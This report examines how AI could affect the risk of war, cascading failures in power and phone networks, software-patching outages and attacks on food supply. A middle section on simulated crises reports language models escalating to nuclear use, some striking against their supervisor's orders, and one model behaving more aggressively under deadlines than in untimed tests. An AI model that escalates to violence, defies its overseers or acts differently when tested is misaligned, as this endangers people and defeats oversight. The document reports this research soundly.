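Civil war needs a separate explanation, because a government has police and an army to stop armed rivals within its borders. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. After accounting for income, they found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war. Civil wars were more common in countries that were poor, populous, mountainous, newly independent or politically unstable. Other things being equal, a country near the bottom of the income range had about an 18 percent chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with 11 percent for a country with a typical income and 1 percent for one near the top.

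Fearon and Laitin think poverty makes civil war more likely mainly because poor countries tend to have weak governments. A few hundred rebels can survive for years where roads are bad and the police are poorly informed or corrupt. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on poor people having less to lose by joining a rebellion. National income can't show which explanation is right, because low income goes with both weak government and having less to lose. AI could add to the risk in either case, by weakening governments or by putting people out of work, but a rich country would start from a very low risk.

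Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) tried to forecast which countries would become unstable. They studied instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars and collapses of democracy, and compared each affected country with others that were stable at the time. Their model used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80 percent accuracy two years in advance.

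Regime type was the best predictor of instability. The most dangerous regimes were partial democracies split into factions that each tried to win power for their own group. Full democracies and full dictatorships were much more stable. Polarisation would therefore be more worrying if it weakened a democracy's institutions than if they stayed strong. The study can't show whether AI would weaken institutions in this way.

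As with screening for violent extremists, most of the model's warnings would be false alarms. Suppose three of the world's 160 or so countries will become unstable, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the unstable countries and 80 percent of the stable ones. It would flag about 34 countries, of which only two or three would become unstable. The list would still help in deciding where to send mediators.

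Once a civil war starts, a commitment problem can make it hard to end. Rebels who give up their weapons have to trust a government that no longer needs to bargain with them.

### Faster decisions and false alarms

AI could also increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose two states again dispute a territory worth 100 and war costs each of them 10, but whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each state can then expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no split of the territory gives both states that much. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. Cyberattacks that disable a rival's communications at the start of a war may create such an advantage.

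Leaders who fear a first strike have less time to check a warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A system that responded automatically would have acted on the warning without anyone judging whether it was real.

Officers are often right to doubt a warning of attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 9 percent. If AI reduced false alarms to one day in 100,000, that chance would rise to 91 percent. Fewer false alarms could prevent wars, but officers might also stop questioning a system that was almost always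 right.

Two automated systems could also respond to each other before anyone understood what was happening. Trading algorithms reacting to each other contributed to the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A missile strike can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements don't specify how much the people in charge will depend on AI for information and advice.

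### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of the models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

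Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

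At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. When the game had a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have missed how aggressive it can become.

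The game's rules probably explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. Making concessions was therefore usually a poor strategy. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without.

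*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models with separate multiple-choice questions. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models gave about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

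The advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

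Repetition explains part of the contrast with Payne's results. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in almost half of games. The rules, the different models and the way each side reacted to the other probably explain the rest of the gap up to 95 percent.

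The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When their side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. It also launched less often on English prompts when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent presented the task as a board game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so the high launch rates are weak evidence of how models would advise a real government. The effect of language is more worrying, because it shows that a detail with no military significance can change the recommendation.

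None of these three studies compared the models with people in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues also found that a fixed list of answers can make models look less cooperative than they are. When they allowed models to reject the listed answers in a small sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Officials in a hurry might ask a model for advice once and not discover that its answer would have been different a minute later. This is a more realistic danger than a government letting a chatbot decide on a nuclear strike.

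### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

It is well documented that the campaign used Maven, but not that Maven caused the deaths in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know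 what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

AI was a direct cause if Maven wrongly identified the school as a military target and people would otherwise have spared it. It was an amplifier if the target list was already wrong but the speed of the campaign left too little time to correct it. It was only part of the background if officers would have approved the same strike from the same old information without Maven. The public evidence doesn't settle which is true.

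Militaries can act quickly and still check targets carefully. If an officer needed half an hour to review each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 officers. A large military has enough people to do that. Planners can also review targets before a war begins, but their information may be out of date by the time of the attack. Having a human make the final decision is therefore reassuring only if that person has current information and enough time to reject a target.

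The Minab strike shows how AI might affect the way a war is fought, but it is not evidence that AI makes wars more likely to start.

### What holds states back

Nuclear weapons can make war too costly even for a state that expects to decline. In the two-period model, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 no longer leads to war once fighting would cost the declining state more than 0.6. Above that cost, the state does better by taking the whole prize today and nothing tomorrow, which is worth 1, than by fighting, which is worth 1.6 minus the cost. Nuclear weapons also limit what a rival could gain from an AI lead. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps some bargaining power, however good the rival's AI is.

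This protection would weaken if AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation. No country is known to be able to do this. But a government that feared a rival could might put its forces on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every war. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Payne adds that the record since 1945 is short and may be partly due to luck.

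Trade also makes war more expensive, but the evidence that it keeps the peace is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found fewer military disputes between countries that traded more, while Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that close economic ties could make disputes more likely. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that leaders care most about the trade they expect in future. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing access to American oil. Restrictions on selling advanced chips could likewise make war more likely if they convinced a rival that it would only fall further behind, although they might also slow the shift in power that makes war tempting.

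Better intelligence helps most when the danger comes from a mistake. Satellite images and inspections could show that a suspicious data centre was running ordinary services, and AI could help analysts review the evidence faster. But if inspectors found that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, they would confirm the other state's reason for attacking. In Fearon's model, preventive war happens between states that agree about how power is shifting.

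Verification is therefore more useful if it comes with limits on the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers used to compensate one another when one gained territory. Rivals in AI could agree to cap the computing power of their largest projects, or share access to the most capable systems. A cap is easier to reverse than shared access, because a state can switch its chips back on but can't take back what its rival has learned about how a system works. A cap is therefore a smaller sacrifice for the leading state but a weaker guarantee for its rival.

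## How failures spread between electricity, communications and emergency services

Electricity, phones and emergency services can fail together without a war or an attack, because each depends on the others. A power cut is the simplest example of how one failure causes others, since phones and emergency services both need electricity.

### A power cut hour by hour

Suppose a region of several million people loses mains power at noon on a weekday. What happens next depends largely on batteries, fuel tanks and stored water. The times below are typical but vary widely between countries and even between neighbouring sites.

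| Service | What keeps it running | Typical time without mains power |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet and digital landlines | A small battery, if any | None, or about an hour |
| Card payments in shops | Usually nothing at the till | None |
| Mobile masts | Batteries | A few minutes to eight hours |
| Tap water | Raised tanks and gravity | Several hours to a day, but none on the top floors of tall buildings |
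| Emergency call centres | Batteries, then generators | A day or more |
| Hospitals | Batteries, then generators | One to four days |

Within a minute of a power cut, trains stop, traffic lights go dark and lifts trap the people inside them. Most shops can no longer take cards, because their tills and routers have lost power even though the bank's computers are still running. Cash machines go off too, so people can spend only the cash they have on them. In hospitals, batteries supply power for the few seconds until the generators start.

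Phones still work at first after a power cut, but so many people use them that the network becomes congested. Over the afternoon, the masts run out of battery one after another, and phones switch to more distant masts, which become busier. By late evening, much of the region may have no signal. Someone there with chest pains can't reach the emergency call centre, even though it still has power, staff and free lines.

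Losing mains power can cause more phone network outages than direct damage from the disaster that cut the power. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, the country's communications regulator found that power loss caused 88 percent of the longer telecoms outages, while direct fire damage caused 1 percent.

On the second day, the main problem is fuel. Hospitals and call centres need fuel deliveries for their generators, but filling stations can't pump without electricity and suppliers can't take orders by phone. Water tanks run low. People who depend on breathing machines at home go to hospital, where staff already have more patients than usual.

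The engineers who restart the grid also need to communicate, because they reconnect it piece by piece and have to match supply with demand at every step. Grid companies keep their own phone networks for this purpose. After a total shutdown, Britain aims to restore 60 percent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Most mobile masts would run out of backup power long before either deadline. Few masts would run out during a two-hour power cut but most would during a twelve-hour one, so the longer cut is likely to do far more than six times the harm.

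### The Iberian blackout and the Optus failure

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Some of those plants had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. A Spanish government inquiry found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few plants that could control voltage, and that some plants did less to control it than the rules required, but Red Eléctrica blamed the plants. The inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack, and nothing suggests that AI played a part.

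Power returned after about 12 hours in Portugal and about 16 in Spain. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including three members of one family killed by carbon monoxide from their home generator. The toll was low for a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. Hospitals had enough fuel, the weather was mild, and engineers restored much of the supply the same evening.

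The Optus failure in Australia that September lasted almost as long, but it blocked only emergency calls. Officials linked two deaths to a few hundred failed calls. That is far more deaths per person affected than in Spain, mainly because everyone who dialled Triple Zero already had an emergency.

The Australian failure was also much harder to notice. People in Madrid knew at once that the power was off, so hospitals switched to generators and police went out to direct traffic. In Australia, phones appeared to work normally, so people had no reason to look for another way to get help until their call failed. Being hard to notice can therefore make a small failure more dangerous for the people it affects than a large, obvious one.

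Neither event lasted into a third day, when generator fuel becomes scarce, so they are weak evidence about how a rich country would cope with a week without power.

### Cascades and shared causes

The Iberian blackout was a cascading failure, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. One plant's disconnection led to the next, and the loss of power stopped trains and cut off phone service. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw, even if none of them depends on another.

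The clearest example of a common cause is the faulty update that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent to its customers in July 2024. The Spokesman-Review's *CrowdStrike blames global IT outage on bug in checking updates* reports that a checking program missed an error in the update, which then crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software ran on more than 8 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies. Menn's *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage* reports that the failure also shut down 911 call centres in the United States.

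Engineers can often stop a cascade by disconnecting the part that is failing. That doesn't help when systems fail from a common cause, because they all already have the flaw and someone has to repair each one. On the first day of the CrowdStrike outage, according to Menn, rebooting worked only if someone talked each user through the steps for their particular machine.

Shared causes also make backups less useful than they look. Suppose a call centre has two phone suppliers, each of which fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both suppliers are down on one day in 10,000. If both rely on the same software, which fails on one day in 1,000, the centre loses all its lines about ten times as often.

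Flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours in September 2025 after the main and backup data routes failed together. American Airlines said two cut fibre-optic cables had disabled both. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also blamed L3Harris, a contractor, for not making sure the backups worked.

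### Why linked networks can collapse suddenly

Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. The networks have equal numbers of nodes, which represent power stations in one and computers in the other. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. Within each network, nodes are linked at random to an average of k others.

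A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main surviving part of its own network. A cascade then unfolds in stages:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. The loss of those computers splits the communications network, and any computers cut off from its main part stop too.
3. The power stations that relied on those computers stop, which splits the power network further.
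4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. For a single network with no partner, the share S that still works at the end satisfies

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS)).

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part that still works. For two interdependent networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the bracket is squared. The share P that still works satisfies

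P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

A single network falls apart when p drops below 1/k. Two interdependent networks collapse when it drops below about 2.46/k. If each node has four links on average, the limits are 25 percent and 61 percent. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Share surviving the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
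|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The interdependent networks cope almost as well as the single one when a fifth of the nodes fail. But when the share of nodes left after the initial failure drops from 62 to 60 percent, they go from damaged to complete collapse. An operator who tested them only with failures of a fifth could wrongly conclude that the dependence hardly matters. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later research, also describes gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in coupled ones.

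Just below the limit, the collapse can also be slow. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the number of stages there grows in proportion to 1/√(p_c − p), where p_c is the critical share. Moving four times closer to the limit therefore doubles the number of stages. Few nodes fail at each stage in the middle of such a cascade, so it may appear to be dying out shortly before it destroys the whole system.

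Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures but make interdependent networks less robust. In a single network, a random failure usually hits a node with few links. In interdependent networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node gets cut off. A network with more hubs also has more poorly connected nodes, if the average number of links stays the same.

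Real infrastructure is more resilient than the model in several ways. The model has no batteries, so a node fails as soon as its partner does, while a real mast's battery may give engineers hours to restore power. In the model, any isolated group of nodes also fails, but a hospital with its own generator can keep operating. Many real components don't depend on the other network at all. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, covers networks that depend on each other only partly. Roni Parshani, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin (2010) found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes gradual again.

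The model also leaves out some dangers. When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines and can overload one far away, even if most of the grid remains connected. Paul Hines and colleagues (2010) concluded that models based only on which components are linked can give a misleading picture of a grid's weak points.

Links between networks can also prevent failures. In simulations by Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017), a communications system could help operators spot overloads and reduce demand in time, so closer coupling sometimes made large blackouts less likely. The model by Buldyrev and colleagues still helps explain how a collapse can be sudden, but its 61 percent limit doesn't apply to any actual grid.

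### The outages of November 2026

AI could start failures like these if attackers used it against a grid or phone network, or if an AI system controlling equipment made a bad decision. Engineers could also break something while rushing to fix flaws that AI had exposed. In November 2026, many people blamed such repairs for a series of outages in the United States.

The run began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email and other office services failed for nearly 24 hours. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* gives the company's explanation. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix on the gateway servers that direct traffic to these services, but the fix had a defect that could freeze a server under heavy load. Load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker hardware, and it caused no problems for three months. Then an automated system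 moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway as its email while about 14 percent of the servers were out of service.

This was dangerous because the remaining servers had little spare capacity. Suppose 100 servers share work that needs at least 80 of them. With 14 out of service, the other 86 run at 93 percent of capacity. If a defect freezes seven more, the remaining 79 can't handle the work, and every further failure adds to the load on the rest. At Microsoft, the system that normally protects users by moving them to healthy servers spread the overload, and more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Restarted servers froze again because all the waiting traffic arrived at once. Business Standard reports that staff in British hospitals and GP surgeries lost access to email and to systems they used to share patient information.

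The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country after an upgrade went wrong at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from L3Harris was replacing an old copper connection with fibre. The new line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and the router could not configure itself. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

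L3Harris instead stressed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Each party puts more of the blame on someone else, but they agree that the flood of messages disabled the network. Older equipment became unstable when it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and flights did not resume until almost five hours after the trouble started. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of them. The roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air all landed safely, according to UA.News (2026).

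JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, also had hours of slow or failed transactions on 16 November, which it blamed on a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Customers of other banks noticed delays when they dealt with Chase, but Zelle, a payment network that many banks share, kept working, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. The trouble therefore reached other banks' customers through individual payments without disabling those banks' systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the bug to a software release that morning.

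### Whether rushed patching was to blame

A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw, and AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes a serious outage. An organisation that installs 60 patches in a month would then have about a 6 percent chance of at least one outage, compared with 70 percent if it installed 1,200. The risk is higher still if engineers skip some tests.

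The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2026 that a "patch wave" was coming. But organisations that wait to install patches are also at risk. Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026) cites a tracker on which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and a confirmed attack had fallen below one day.

The Insider relays a Washington Sun report that, in closed briefings to Congress, bank executives and National Security Agency (NSA) officials blamed the November outages on rushed patching. The Sun relied on three unnamed sources. Cybersecurity experts and some senior officials also thought patching was a likely factor.

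The technical evidence for the theory is strongest for a fourth outage, which hit the NSA's classified network on 17 November. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked it to patches for PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Some systems did not restart after staff installed the patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped researchers find the flaws. The NSA described the work as scheduled maintenance and said its most important functions kept running. The flaws were more than a decade old, and AI amplified their effect by helping to expose them, which forced everyone to fix them at once.

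The theory looks wrong in the FAA's case. The technician was replacing a copper line that was due to go out of service, and had first tried to install the router on 21 October. The installation was rushed in a sense, but it had nothing to do with software flaws. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford also mentioned a similar router failure in 2009 and admitted that the safeguards adopted afterwards had not been effective.

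Microsoft's outage did start with a fix, but the fix had been in place for months, so a rush in November can't explain it. The company also said AI tools were not involved, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). A rush could still explain JPMorgan's outage, because the bank has not said what its software release was for. A bank regulator planned to examine that outage more closely, according to Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

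The timing made a common cause seem more likely than it was. Large organisations often have outages, and after the first few that week, people were looking for more. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* found that four of the 13 faults on a list circulating online rested only on user complaints. Some of those complaints probably came from people trying to pay a Chase customer.

Hurried repairs explain only one of the four main outages, but they are still dangerous. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers had exploited only 1,363 by mid-November, or about 1.4 percent. For now, engineers have to guess which flaws attackers will use. If they could tell in advance, they could test most of the other patches properly.

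### Mistakes in automated control

No large blackout or phone outage is publicly known to have started with an AI system's own decision, but a single mistake in control software or network settings can have enormous effects. In August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without alerting anyone, so operators didn't notice that power lines were touching trees and shutting off. The resulting blackout affected about 55 million people in the United States and Canada.

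In February 2024, an employee of the American phone company AT&T misconfigured part of its mobile network. The network's safety mechanisms then shut parts of it down to contain the damage, and the outage lasted 12 hours. It blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911, according to SC Media's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that nobody had reviewed the employee's work and that AT&T had not tested the change properly.

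Automation can make such mistakes without an employee. In July 2026, a faulty maintenance process removed critical routes from Microsoft's network in the western United States and disrupted its cloud services for several hours (w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026)). As far as anyone has said, the process was ordinary automation, not AI. An AI agent with the same permissions could make more varied changes, and people would find it harder to predict which ones to test for. If many utilities used the same model, it could also make the same mistake at all of them during an unusual event such as an extreme heatwave. Control rooms with different staff are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

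AI could also reduce errors. An AI review of the AT&T employee's change might have caught the mistake, and AI monitoring tools can help engineers find the cause of an outage faster. Whether AI makes networks more reliable overall probably depends on how much it is allowed to change without a person's approval.

### Attacks on power grids

The AI governance organisation GovAI has examined a scenario in which a cyberattack cuts off power to 100 million Americans for a week and costs the economy $100 billion. The commentator Michael Snyder describes its analysis in a newsletter about threats to the grid. The cost is plausible. The 2003 blackout affected about 45 million Americans, mostly for one or two days, and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Scaling that up by people and days gives very roughly $30 billion to $160 billion.

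A plausible estimate of the attack's cost does not show how likely the attack is, and GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely. The American grid consists of several regional systems, so one attack would be unlikely to black out the whole country.

Hackers are trying to reach industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run machinery in power plants, waterworks and factories. In July, hackers linked to Iran forced a small British power facility to shut down for four days, but the wider grid was never at risk. Attacks on more than 100 American water facilities led to low pressure in some places and a notice to boil water in Georgia. The damage was minor in all of these cases, although Snyder presents them as signs of a coming catastrophe.

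Cyberattacks have very rarely caused blackouts, and the best-documented blackouts were short. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours and flooded a power company's phone lines so that customers couldn't report the outage. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In December 2025, Polish officials said they had stopped an attack on two heat and power plants and a renewable energy system before anyone lost electricity. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm, a hacking group that works for the Russian state.

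Storms cause far longer blackouts than cyberattacks because they destroy lines and pylons. After a cyberattack, the equipment is often intact, and workers can drive to substations and switch the power back on by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. Protective devices also disconnect many machines before a dangerous command can damage them. Few attackers have both the skill and a motive to attack a grid. Criminals can make more money by stealing data or demanding ransoms, and governments that could attack a rival's grid risk retaliation.

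AI mainly reduces the skill needed to attack industrial equipment. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer virus that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2009, took years to prepare, and its makers built a replica of the Iranian equipment to test it. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, says hackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. Lee adds that much of this equipment has weak defences because it used to be difficult to attack, according to a Financial Times article that Antena 3 published in Romanian. Operators also can't simply turn off a railway or a power plant to install a patch, so known flaws may go unfixed for a long time. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast a growing divide by 2027 between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that don't.

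Knowing how a controller works is still not enough to cause a week-long regional blackout. Attackers would also have to undo repairs faster than engineers could make them, or destroy equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which can take two years or more to arrive. In a 2007 test, US government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending computer commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. Doing the same at dozens of well-protected sites at once would be much harder, because the sites use different equipment and attackers would need access to all of them before anyone noticed.

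## Interruptions to the food supply

Shops can run out of food even when the harvest is good and the power is on, because getting food to customers also takes fuel, cold storage, ordering software and a way to pay. AI could help attackers disable any of these, though the largest recent attack on food shops was probably possible without AI.

### From farm to shop

The supply chain starts months before the harvest, with fertiliser that factories make mostly from natural gas. Roughly half the world's population depends on food grown with this fertiliser.

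| Stage | What it needs | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser and pesticides | Natural gas, electricity, shipping | Harvests shrink months later |
| Farm | Diesel, and electricity for milking, irrigation and ventilation | Crops stay in the field, and poultry can suffocate within hours |
| Processing | Electricity, refrigeration, clean water | Farmers have nowhere to send milk and animals |
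| Warehouse | Refrigeration, ordering software | Staff don't know what to load or where to send it |
| Lorries | Diesel, refrigeration | Food stays in the warehouse |
| Shop | Electricity, refrigeration, tills, card payments | Food spoils, or customers can't pay for it |

A failure near the top of the table takes months to affect shoppers, which gives importers time to look for food elsewhere, but one near the bottom can take only hours.

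The food supply depends on some things that are easy to miss. In September 2021, high gas prices led a company to shut two British fertiliser factories. The factories also supplied more than half of Britain's commercial carbon dioxide, which slaughterhouses use to stun pigs and packers use to keep meat fresh, so the government paid to restart production. Payment failures can also stop people from getting food. In October 2013, a botched test of a backup system at the contractor Xerox stopped food-benefit cards from working in 17 American states for much of a day. People who relied on the cards couldn't use them to buy food, even though the shops were full.

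### How long stocks last

Suppose a shop has S tins of soup, customers buy b tins a day, and lorries deliver d. If customers buy more than the lorries bring, the shelf is empty after T days, where

T = S/(b − d).

For a shop that has 6,000 tins and normally sells and receives 1,000 a day, the results are:

| Deliveries | Normal purchases | Double purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | Never empty | 6 days |
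| Fall by half | 12 days | 4 days |
| Stop | 6 days | 3 days |

If shoppers buy twice as much as usual, shelves empty as fast as they would if deliveries stopped. Stockpiling, which some shoppers resorted to in November 2026, can therefore cause a shortage even when nothing is wrong with the supply. The missing tins of soup are in some people's kitchens, while people who got to the shop late may have none. Milk and bread run out much sooner than soup, because shops keep only a day or two's worth of them.

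Supermarkets could hold more stock, but storage costs money and fresh food goes off, so their software orders replacements as items are sold. This makes stocks slow to recover after an interruption. If the warehouse can send at most 1,200 tins of soup a day and customers go back to buying 1,000, an empty shelf takes 30 days to return to 6,000 tins. The shelf would have soup on it throughout, but a second interruption in that month would empty it faster than the first.

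### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French food shops. CERT-FR's official account, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), reports about 700 affected sites, most of them supermarkets, and at least 15 fires. The attackers also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories.

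Commercial freezers warm up briefly at set times to melt the frost inside them. The attackers set this defrosting to 50°C and kept it running for about six hours, according to Clubic's *Des pirates ont fait chauffer les frigos de supermarchés*. Shops that the attackers reached later in the night could save some of their stock, but the other shops had to throw away whatever had become too warm.

CERT-FR gives no total for the losses. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that the Intermarché chain alone lost tens of millions of euros in a day, while one supermarket owner gave the same range for the whole country. LBC's *British supermarkets on high alert as freezers across Europe hit* puts losses per store at from tens of thousands of euros to more than €130,000. If the average was between €50,000 and €130,000, 700 sites would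 have lost €35 million to €91 million, so a national total in the tens of millions is believable. Intermarché expected that insurance would not cover its losses.

France did not go short of food, because the attack affected only about 7 percent of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. If all their customers had switched to the other supermarkets, purchases there would have risen by about 7.5 percent. With normal deliveries, a six-day stock would then have taken 80 days to run out. If the attack had affected half the supermarkets, purchases at the rest would have doubled and the same stock would have run out in six days.

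The attackers did not need exceptional skill, because shops had connected their refrigeration controllers directly to the internet, often with outdated software and weak or default passwords. These connections let technicians adjust the equipment remotely. A European food safety rule from 2005 also encouraged shops to go online. It requires businesses to record the temperature of frozen food and keep the records for at least a year, and Boursorama's *Des frigos de supermarchés exposés aux cyberattaques* describes how online storage became the usual way to handle that data.

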